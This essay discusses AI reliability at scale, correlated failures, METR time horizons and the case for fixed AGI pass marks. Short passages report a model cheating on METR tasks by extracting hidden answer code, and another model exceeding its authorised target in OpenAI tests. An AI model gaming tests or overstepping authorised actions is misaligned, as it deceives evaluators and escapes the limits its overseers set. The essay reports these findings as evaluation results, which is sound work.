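AI models have become better at noticing when they lack information. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes an OpenAI demonstration in which two models had to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking anything, while GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter. However, OpenAI chose the example, and asking for a missing fact is easier than recognising a misunderstanding. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude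 Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On an open-ended research task, it also made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. A system will not ask for help with such mistakes if it does not notice them.

People's gaps also differ, so a colleague can often catch what someone else has missed. Copies of one AI model mostly share the same gaps, so they are much less likely to catch each other's mistakes.

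### A billion users

Suppose a system fails once in every million requests. Someone who made 50 requests each working day would take about 80 years to make a million, so most people would never see the failure. But OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them made one request a week, the failure would occur about 1,200 times a week.

At this scale, the developer should plan for a failure that an individual user could reasonably ignore. If one failure in a hundred caused a serious injury, there would be about 12 injuries a week. This doesn't show that the system is worse than people, who would also make mistakes if they did the same billion tasks.

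Ordinary testing is very unlikely to find such a failure. By the rule of three, testers would need about three million passes in a row on random requests to be confident that the failure rate was below one in a million.

### Long jobs

Small failure rates also matter when a job has many steps. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing 100 steps is

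0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To finish nine such jobs in ten, it would have to get about 99.9% of the steps right.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody repairs them. The second assumption is often false. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes robots that folded clothes successfully 778 times, a 99.1% success rate. At that rate, the chance of folding 100 garments without a failure is about 40%, but a badly folded shirt doesn't spoil the other 99. The robots' developers wrote that the remaining failures come from difficult cases that appear only after repeated real-world use. For laundry, it is reasonable to find those cases by using the robots and refolding a few shirts.

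METR times skilled professionals on a set of software tasks, then has an AI model try the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate. These horizons measure task difficulty, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

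In September 2026, Huxiu reported that the time GPT-6 can work independently drops from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required reliability rises from 50% to 80%. These numbers almost certainly belong to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. METR's estimates for that model were 11 hours 59 minutes and 1 hour 10 minutes, so Huxiu's figures are poor evidence about Astra.

The drop is still informative about Opus 4.6. If the model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any point in a task, a 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of

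12 × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 3.9 hours.

METR's estimate was less than a third of that, so the model must have failed many short tasks for reasons other than their length. METR saw something similar with GPT-5. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's curve also gives a rough idea of how reliable Opus 4.6 was on shorter tasks. With h as the 50% horizon, the chance p of success on a task of length t follows

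ln[p/(1 − p)] = β × ln(h/t).

The two published horizons imply that β is about 0.6. The model would then fail about one in 14 tasks that take a person ten minutes, and it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds or less. The 20-second figure comes from extending the curve much too far to count as a measurement. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

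Even the 50% horizon is uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks and that some of the human completion times for those tasks were guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that their doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

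Models have improved since February. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November, METR updated its results with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were still improving quickly but did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

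Models are much less reliable on the work that AI companies give them than METR's software tasks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolates from benchmark results to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data on its own research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes). Part of the difference arises because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, while work inside a company depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. A new employee would find that work harder too, but someone deciding whether to let a system do it unsupervised still needs to know how reliably the system does it.

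Two reports on OpenAI's agents support this caution, since they describe failures too common to be called rare. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that, of the successful tasks expected to take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

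### Passing once and passing every time

A system can look reliable if testers give it several tries and count only the best one. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models three times on each of 199 tasks, including scheduling, retrieving data from several services and advising a simulated client. They counted how many tasks each model passed at least once and how many it passed every time.

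| Model | Passed at least once | Passed all three times | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 70.4% | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 60.3% | 18.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 57.8% | 25.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.3% | 40.2% | 29.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 30.7% | 5.5% | 25.2 |

Gemini and Claude were almost level on the first measure, but Claude had far more tasks that it passed every time. On a separate set of 101 tasks with videos, documents and other visual material, GPT-5.4 passed 55.5% at least once and 25.7% all three times. All these models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones are probably more consistent.

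Ye and colleagues also made some requests to the simulated services return an error or take several seconds longer, raising the chance of a problem in steps from zero to 60%. The share of tasks that models passed at least once hardly changed, but the share they passed every time fell by up to 24 points. Claude Opus 4.6 coped best and still passed 56.5% of the general tasks all three times at the highest setting. Real services have faults too, so a test in which everything works will overstate how consistent a system is in use.

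One correct answer in three tries may be enough for someone who can recognise it, such as a programmer with thorough automated tests, but someone who asks for medical advice and cannot judge it needs the first answer to be right.

### Copies that fail together

If 1,000 clerks each have a 1% chance of misreading a new tax form, and their mistakes are independent, about ten of them will misread it, and more than 25 would be very surprising. If 1,000 copies of one AI model do the work instead, and there is a 1% chance that the model can't read the form at all, the expected number of mistakes is still ten. But there is a 99% chance that every copy gets it right and a 1% chance that every copy gets it wrong.

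| | Expected mistakes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent clerks | 10 | 3 |
| 1,000 copies with the same weakness | 10 | 99 |

An average failure rate doesn't show this difference. An office can correct ten forms in an afternoon but may have no way to correct a thousand, particularly if every other office uses the same model.

Shared failures also weaken second opinions. If three reviewers each miss 5% of errors independently, all three will miss about one error in 8,000. If the reviewers are copies of one model and always miss the same errors, all three will miss one in 20. Using models from different companies helps only partly, because they often fail on the same prompts.

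Models generate text partly at random, so one copy may succeed where another fails. But most of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining failures in Kelly and colleagues' tests were persistent, and copies are likely to share persistent failures. A developer can fix a shared weakness in every copy at once, which is faster than retraining a thousand clerks.

### People who look for the failure

How often a failure happens in normal use is a poor guide to how often it will happen once someone benefits from causing it. Suppose one input in a million makes a payment system approve a fraudulent transfer. A tester who tries 1,000 random inputs has a 0.1% chance of finding one. A thief whose software tries a million has a 63% chance, and can then reuse that input until someone blocks it. The adversaries that beat the Go program KataGo worked this way.

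Attackers do not usually search at random, so they may need far fewer tries than a random search would. They also need only one weakness that works, whereas the developer has to worry about all of them.

Sometimes the AI system itself searches for faults in a test. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting such faults or using methods the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same kind of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A fault that human test takers would almost never find can decide a score if a capable model is looking for a way to pass.

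### When a failure can be ignored

A comment on *METR Time Horizons*, an online forum post, points out that users need a higher success rate when failure is costly or when they cannot easily check the result. A simple calculation shows how much these two things matter. Let b be the value of a successful result, c the cost of a failure that nobody notices, and v the chance that the user notices a failure in time. If noticed failures cost nothing, a system with failure rate f is worth using as long as

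(1 − f) × b > f × (1 − v) × c.

Suppose a success is worth $20 and an unnoticed failure costs $200. If the user never notices failures, the system is worth using with a failure rate of up to about 9%. If an unnoticed failure costs $2 million, the limit drops to about one in 100,000. If the user catches 99% of those failures, the limit rises to about one in 1,000. How much a weakness matters can therefore depend on the job, and checking the output well can help as much as using a much better model.

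This calculation is suited to deciding whether to use a system for a particular job, but not whether the system is generally intelligent, because the consequences of a mistake don't affect how wide a range of tasks the system can do.

| Decision | A failure can be ignored if | It counts if |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a system generally intelligent | few people can do the task, or the system learns it when taught | most people can do it, even if they seldom need to |
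| Forecasting how much work AI will take over | someone can catch and repair it cheaply | checking takes as long as doing the work |
| Letting a system work unsupervised | it does little damage even with all the copies in use | one case could be disastrous, or many copies could fail together |
| Using a system that people may attack | nobody can profit from triggering it | an attacker could find it and benefit, however rare it is |

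A system can be generally intelligent but unfit for a particular job, or the reverse. Nearly all adults are generally intelligent, but airlines let very few of them fly a plane. An autopilot can hold a course for hours without having any general intelligence. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks from its work. Two of the six led Epoch's index of general capability. Failing to meet one employer's standard doesn't show that a model lacks general intelligence, but it is a good reason not to give the model that job.

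Burnell and colleagues make the same distinction. They write that cognitive tests cannot replace testing a system on the work it will do, and that testers must separately examine its propensities, such as how willing it is to take risks. Ye and colleagues build such a limit into the scoring of Claw-Eval. 86 of its 300 tasks forbid certain actions, and a model that takes one scores zero for that attempt, however well it does the rest.

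A more capable model does not necessarily behave more safely. OpenAI tested how its models behave when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol's result would be a good reason to keep it away from live computer systems even if it could do every cognitive task that people can.

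## Should a fixed pass mark be required?

A pass mark agreed in advance ought to make a later claim of AGI easy to check. Some people and companies have staked money or contract rights on a written definition. No one has yet won or lost under any of these definitions, but the people who wrote them have already had to clarify one and abandon another.

### Bets and forecasts

In December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. If this were an ordinary wager, it would make sense for Brundage only if he put his chance of winning above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. But both men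 have promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charities.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
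| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The 80% pass mark is stricter than it looks, because a system that could do everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would pass only six of the ten tasks. To reach eight, it would also have to pass two of the four hardest. One reader commented under the bet that the tasks involving books, screenplays and discoveries verged on superintelligence.

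The judges, whom both men must accept, have a lot of discretion. They can count a task as feasible even if nobody has tried it, as long as it would take modest effort, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify. After experts discussed the mathematics task, Marcus and Brundage clarified it by suggesting 20 papers from different areas, all of which the system must convert correctly. A system that succeeded on 95% of such papers would get all 20 right 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time.

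The bet is still open. Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance of winning. That forecast is too old to be much of a guide to his chances now.

Metaculus also hosts a question about when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, a single system must score at least 75% in every subject of a well-known multiple-choice exam and average at least 90% across all 57 subjects. A system that scored 95% in 56 subjects and 70% in the last would average 94.6% and still fail. The system must also solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt, pass for human in a two-hour conversation, and assemble a detailed model car. A system that could do every cognitive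 task people can would still fail if it couldn't assemble the car, so the forecast arrival date depends partly on progress in robotics.

An older bet, made in 2002 for $20,000, uses interviews instead of a list of tasks. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. Three judges each interview the computer and three people, spending two hours with each. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as good as that of two of the people.

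That bet is also undecided. Language models have passed for human in five-minute chats, but the rules require long interviews. Those interviews are a strength of this test because the judges can ask anything they like, even though the pass mark is exact.

### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

Far more money depended on the definition of AGI in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. In 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter is hard to apply in a contract.

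| Terms | Test for AGI | Who decides | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | No public test beyond the Charter's definition | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI | Microsoft's exclusive rights |
| October 2025 | A contractual definition that the announcement did not give | An expert panel, after OpenAI declares AGI | Revenue share, exclusivity and some research rights |
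| April 2026 | None mentioned | Nobody | Nothing in the announced terms |

The $100 billion was the most that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to receive. The figure is exact, but it measures earnings rather than general ability. A company could earn that much from a system that does one thing extremely well, and would not earn it from a system that could do everything if it gave that system away.

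Who made the decision also mattered. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would continue through 2032 even if OpenAI built an AGI. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft jointly stated that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed.

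Two months later, the companies replaced these terms. Their announcements on 27 April (OpenAI, 2026; Microsoft, 2026) list the same new terms, and neither mentions AGI. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. This is the natural reading, although the companies did not say so explicitly.

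AGI may still matter in other contracts. Amazon's agreement with OpenAI includes a milestone that could require Amazon to invest another $35 billion at five business days' notice. The public filing does not identify the milestone, but GeekWire reports speculation that it may be AGI.

### The claims of September 2026

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, and one asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. According to Huxiu, he replied that the term was no longer connected to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission or a spiritual concept. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, and the revenue share would have ended if the panel agreed. By September 2026, his statement had no consequences under the announced terms.

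OpenAI's leaders disagreed on how close the company was to AGI. Huxiu reports that about a week earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had said OpenAI was not quite at AGI but by the end of 2026 would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the company 80% of the way there. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

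On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived with Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that he said it was trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting a post that said 300,000. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) contrasts the announcement with a call the same day from OpenAI's chief scientist for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

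Jensen Huang had already declared AGI in March that year. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that claim and noted that no one could agree on what it meant. Huang based the March claim on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). If AGI had arrived by March, Astra can't have brought it about in September.

Neither Brockman nor Jensen Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold. AGI Society therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game to the Marcus–Brundage tasks, and concluded that no generally accepted test exists. For some tests, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting one system with another's work. An OpenAI model more capable than Astra had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and Astra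 then formalized and checked it.

Nobody had set a pass mark, so readers could draw almost any conclusion from the launch results. Excluding composite indexes, OpenAI published 31 capability scores for Astra as percentages. Astra scored at least 90% on 11 of them, at least 75% on 13 and at least 50% on 25. Without human baselines, these counts don't show how Astra compares with people.

Critics rejected the announcement for different reasons. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. By November, the results of counting tests had more or less supported his prediction, though the people in those comparisons were not eight-year-olds. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued that no definition was stable enough to support a verdict,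 an objection that would apply even if Astra could count.

Some of the researchers who had worked on AGI longest also disagreed. Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only things he could do himself, though faster, and lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, said a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived years earlier, with the first language models.

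Bach and Agüera y Arcas disagree about what intelligence is, so they could go on disagreeing about a system much better than Astra. Their disagreement therefore doesn't show that Astra isn't an AGI. Huxiu argues that it does, because the arguments should have stopped if a system had really crossed the threshold.

### The case for a fixed mark

The argument for requiring a mark has four premises.

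1. Investors, companies and governments act on claims that AGI has arrived.
2. The people who make these claims often benefit from them.
3. If they can choose a standard after seeing the results, they can choose one that their system meets.
4. A mark set in advance takes that choice away and lets outsiders check the claim.

If all four are true, a declaration should count only when a system has reached a mark that someone set beforehand.

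Nvidia's sales are an obvious example of the second premise, but critics have interests too. Marcus has a bet and a reputation at stake. Because of these interests, nobody should have to take either side's word about Astra, though having an interest doesn't make anyone wrong.

The third premise is the strongest. If a system has an independent 20% chance of meeting each of eight published definitions, it has a 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83% chance of meeting at least one. Real definitions overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but someone who can choose a definition afterwards still has a much better chance of declaring success than someone who named one in advance.

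Critics can also choose the standard that suits them. Forrester complains that Marcus helped develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but then moved the debate to the harder tasks in his bet. The complaint is partly unfair, because Marcus signed the bet in 2024, before the definition came out in 2025, and didn't invent a harder test after seeing Astra. But he had two standards available, and he would have answered the complaint if he had named one of them as decisive before the launch.

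The fourth premise is only partly true, because someone who has committed to a pass mark can still choose the harness, the comparison group, the number of attempts and the graders. The rule has to fix those as well.

Supporters of a mark also argue that contracts and laws need a trigger that courts can apply. The Microsoft contract is mixed evidence for this, because its uncertain trigger caused a lot of trouble, but the companies solved the problem with calendar dates instead of a better definition. A law about dangerous capabilities could also avoid defining AGI, by naming the capability it covers. AGI would be a useful trigger only where the consequences depend on how broad an AI's abilities are, for example in a programme to support workers once AI can do most kinds of office job.

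### Arbitrary numbers and vague borders

The most common objection is that any number would be arbitrary. Ability rises gradually, and nothing special happens between pass rates of 89% and 90%. Goertzel makes a similar point about the performance bar when he calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

Laws often set fixed limits on continuous scales. Many countries forbid driving with more than 0.05% or 0.08% alcohol in the blood, although a driver just below the limit is about as dangerous as one just above it. A clear limit is easier to enforce than a ban on driving while "too drunk", and legislators can defend a limit in that range because researchers have measured how crash risk rises with blood alcohol. Nobody has comparable data for AGI on what changes as a system's pass rate rises from 80% to 95%. The objection to a fixed pass mark is therefore mainly that there is no evidence for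 choosing one number over another, rather than that any fixed number is somewhat arbitrary.

Another possibility is to accept that AGI has vague borders, as the Alps do. A pocket calculator is clearly not an AGI, and a system that matched skilled adults at every cognitive task we could think of clearly would be, but some systems in between would be hard to classify. Testers could therefore set two marks. For example, a system that scored below 80% would not count as an AGI, one that scored above 97% would, and anything between them would be a borderline case.

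The two marks would also be arbitrary, but less would depend on them, because crossing the lower one would move a system from "no" to "borderline" instead of from "no" to "yes". However, many systems would stay borderline for years, which would not help a court that has to decide whether to enforce a contract.

Vagueness also explains only part of the disagreement. People who argue about where the Alps end agree on what mountains are, but people who argue about AGI may not be measuring the same thing. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as art or democracy. Competent speakers keep arguing about what counts as art or democracy because people use the words to approve as well as to describe. A pass mark can make a vague border precise without settling which concept people ought to use.

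### What moving a cutoff does

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a pass mark works in practice. It tests AI agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, comparing products or finding a flat to rent. The tasks have no single correct answer. In the rental task, for example, an agent can recommend any one, two or three flats, as long as it calculates the costs correctly and the listings support its claims.

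An AI judge scores each part of the result from 1 to 5, and the total is a weighted average of these scores. A task passes only if the total is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. The rule is therefore partly compensatory and partly conjunctive. For example, if a result has five equally weighted parts and four score 5 while one scores 2, the average is 4.4 out of 5, or 88%, but the task fails because of the 2. It would pass if that part scored 3.

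People can reasonably disagree about that point. When two people scored 72 parts independently, their agreement was 0.642, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The AI judge agreed with them about as well, at 0.628.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest pass rate, 54.55% (42 of the 77 tasks). Across all 23 combinations of model and software, agents passed 32.30% of the time. These low figures partly reflect a demanding cutoff. To see how much a cutoff can matter, suppose three agents have normally distributed scores, with averages of 80%, 75% and 70% and a standard deviation of 12 points each.

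| Score needed to pass a task | Agent A (average 80%) | Agent B (average 75%) | Agent C (average 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | passes 66% | passes 50% | passes 34% |
| 85% | passes 34% | passes 20% | passes 11% |
| 95% | passes 11% | passes 5% | passes 2% |

Agent A ranks first at all three cutoffs, but its pass rate falls from about two-thirds at the lowest to about a tenth at the highest. Any of the cutoffs can therefore be used to find the best agent, but whether Agent A passes "most" tasks depends on which one the testers chose. Rankings can also change when some agents are more erratic than others, because an agent that alternates between excellent and terrible work gains on steadier rivals as the cutoff rises.

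Claims of AGI depend on the pass rate itself, so they are much more vulnerable to this problem than rankings are. The pass rate also depends on the model's settings. GPT-6 Sol passed 29.87% of EverydayBench tasks at low effort and 45.45% at maximum effort, so it would fail a 40% mark at low effort but pass it at maximum effort.

The date of grading can also affect the score. Huang and colleagues graded the same finished work three times while prices and listings on the web changed. The average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days. An agent could therefore pass at first and fail a month later on the same work. When the researchers instead ran three agents afresh a month apart and graded them promptly, they found no systematic decline, and the differences between runs were small compared with the gaps between agents.

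### Known targets and closed lists

Publishing a target gives developers a reason to train for it. The leaked answers and memorised tests of 2026 are good evidence that they do. Developers would put more effort into reaching an official AGI mark than into an ordinary benchmark because a pass would be worth more.

This is a reason to keep the tasks secret, but not the pass mark. A driving examiner can publish how many mistakes a candidate may make without publishing the route. Huang and colleagues similarly fix what a good result must achieve and let each agent find its own solution. In the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, the computer's developers have known the pass rule for more than two decades, but they can't know what the judges will ask.

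Keeping the tasks secret only partly solves the problem, because developers can still guess what kinds of task will come up. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the tasks for mistakes, so testers would need to publish each set after using it and write another.

A pass mark on a closed list of tasks also does not cover any task outside the list. If developers know that a system needs 90% on ten named abilities, the mark gives them no reason to work on an eleventh, so the list may become less representative of what the system can do as its score rises. Finding failures on other tasks requires a search that is not limited to a list.

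Defenders of a pass mark can accept the objection from untested tasks, which shows that reaching the mark is not sufficient for general intelligence. They can still require a system to reach the mark before anyone declares it generally intelligent. A system that reaches only 60% on a fair test has no claim to be general, whatever else testers might find.

### Is AGI worth declaring?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that a declaration of AGI would give businesses and governments no particular reason to act differently the next day. They say no level of ability marks a sudden change in AI's effects on the world. Companies have to build products around a new system, workers have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt, which can take decades. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic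 bomb, which was an unmistakable achievement with immediate effects.

If they are right, choosing a pass mark is mostly wasted effort. The end of the Microsoft clause fits their view, since two companies with a great deal at stake decided they could manage without a definition. Brockman's statement also fits, because it triggered nothing in the announced terms of that contract.

But a term can influence people even if it is a poor guide to action. Investors who hear that AGI has arrived may pay more for a company, and voters may put more pressure on governments. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that those people should ignore the word. That is good advice, but many won't take it, so it is useful to be able to tell them whether a claim of AGI rests on a test or only on an executive's impression.

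Their argument also has less force against a narrower use of pass marks that doesn't assume a sudden change. A government preparing for job losses may want to know when AI can do most clerical tasks. It needs the same measurement every few months, and perhaps a mark at which it starts to spend money.

### Who sets the rule

Any mark gives power to the people who choose it. Aguilera Briones would therefore assess a definition by asking who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check this, and who may revise it. He argues that a safety standard is suspect if the regulated company wrote it, however good its technical content.

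The rules described above look quite different when compared in this way.

| Rule | Who wrote it | Who certifies a pass | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus–Brundage bet | A sceptic and an optimist together | Judges whom both accept | The two of them |
| OpenAI–Microsoft terms of October 2025 | The two companies | An expert panel, if OpenAI first declares AGI | The two companies |
| ARC-AGI-3 scoring | ARC Prize | ARC Prize | ARC Prize |
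| Claims by Brockman and Jensen Huang | Nobody | The speakers | The speakers |

The bet between Marcus and Brundage has the best arrangement for setting rules, even though some of its tasks are too hard for a test of ordinary general intelligence. Marcus wanted difficult tasks and Brundage wanted achievable ones, so each had a reason to object to a rule that favoured the other. Developers and their critics could write the rules for public standards together in the same way, before either side knows the results.

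As OpenAI described it, the panel of October 2025 would verify a declaration that OpenAI had already made. That protects Microsoft if OpenAI declares AGI too early, but not if OpenAI reaches AGI and doesn't declare it. This flaw would be more serious in a law that began regulating developers when they declared AGI, because they would have a reason never to declare it. An outside body would need the power to start a test itself and to get access to the system.

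Governments also have to decide whether to use someone else's definition. Aguilera Briones coins the term "definitional sovereignty" for a country's ability to challenge, certify and revise an imported threshold. Huxiu observes that the prominent definitions all come from people trying to build AGI, and that Chinese developers had no part in writing them, although their models are catching up quickly. A country without its own experts would have trouble contesting a foreign company's claim to have built AGI, however carefully the country's law defined it.

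Public control has its own risks. Officials may choose easy tests to promote a national company or hard ones to postpone regulation. A committee may also revise a test so slowly that developers have trained for it by the time it is ready. Aguilera Briones's questions expose such problems, but they don't settle which institution should make the final decision.

### Choosing between the options

The choice is wider than having a fixed mark or having nothing.

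| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mark on a list of tasks | Anyone can check whether a system passed | Says nothing about tasks outside the list |
| Graded levels, as in "Levels of AGI" | Shows progress without a single yes or no | Each level still needs its own pass mark |
| Profile without a verdict, as Burnell and colleagues propose | Keeps weak abilities visible | Leaves readers to decide what counts as AGI |
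| Fixed mark followed by an open search | Tests both known and unforeseen tasks | Costs more and needs a rule for when to stop |

Graded levels still need pass marks, but missing one matters less. A company whose system narrowly misses one level can still report the level below, so it has less reason to dispute a point or two.

For most practical purposes, a profile is the best choice. An employer who needs bookkeeping done, or a regulator worried about cyberattacks, learns more from the relevant scores than from a verdict on general intelligence. But a profile can't settle a bet or show whether a company's announcement is true, because people looking at the same ten scores can still disagree about whether the system is AGI, as they did about Astra's launch results.

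A system should reach a pass mark and then undergo an open search for failures before anyone publicly declares it generally intelligent. There is no good case for making everyone use the same mark, since nobody has shown that 90% is better than 85% or 95%, but there is a much better case for making each claimant commit to one. Before the final tests, a company would publish its definition of general intelligence, how testers will draw the tasks, the performance bar, the human comparison group, the harness, the pass mark and any ability that must reach a minimum. An outside body would run the tests. If the system passed, critics would have full access for a fixed period to look for ordinary tasks that it fails.

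Companies could still choose a low mark under this procedure, but everyone would see it. If OpenAI had announced before Astra's launch that 60% on a set of office tasks would make the model an AGI, people could have argued about whether that was enough while the result was still unknown. Instead, they argued about the term "AGI", which Brockman had not defined and his chief executive had called irrelevant.

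Astra might well have reached such a mark, depending on the tasks. It would probably have failed the search that followed, because it had trouble counting objects in pictures. OpenAI could have excluded vision from its definition in advance, but would then have had to say that it was claiming general intelligence only for tasks that don't require sight.
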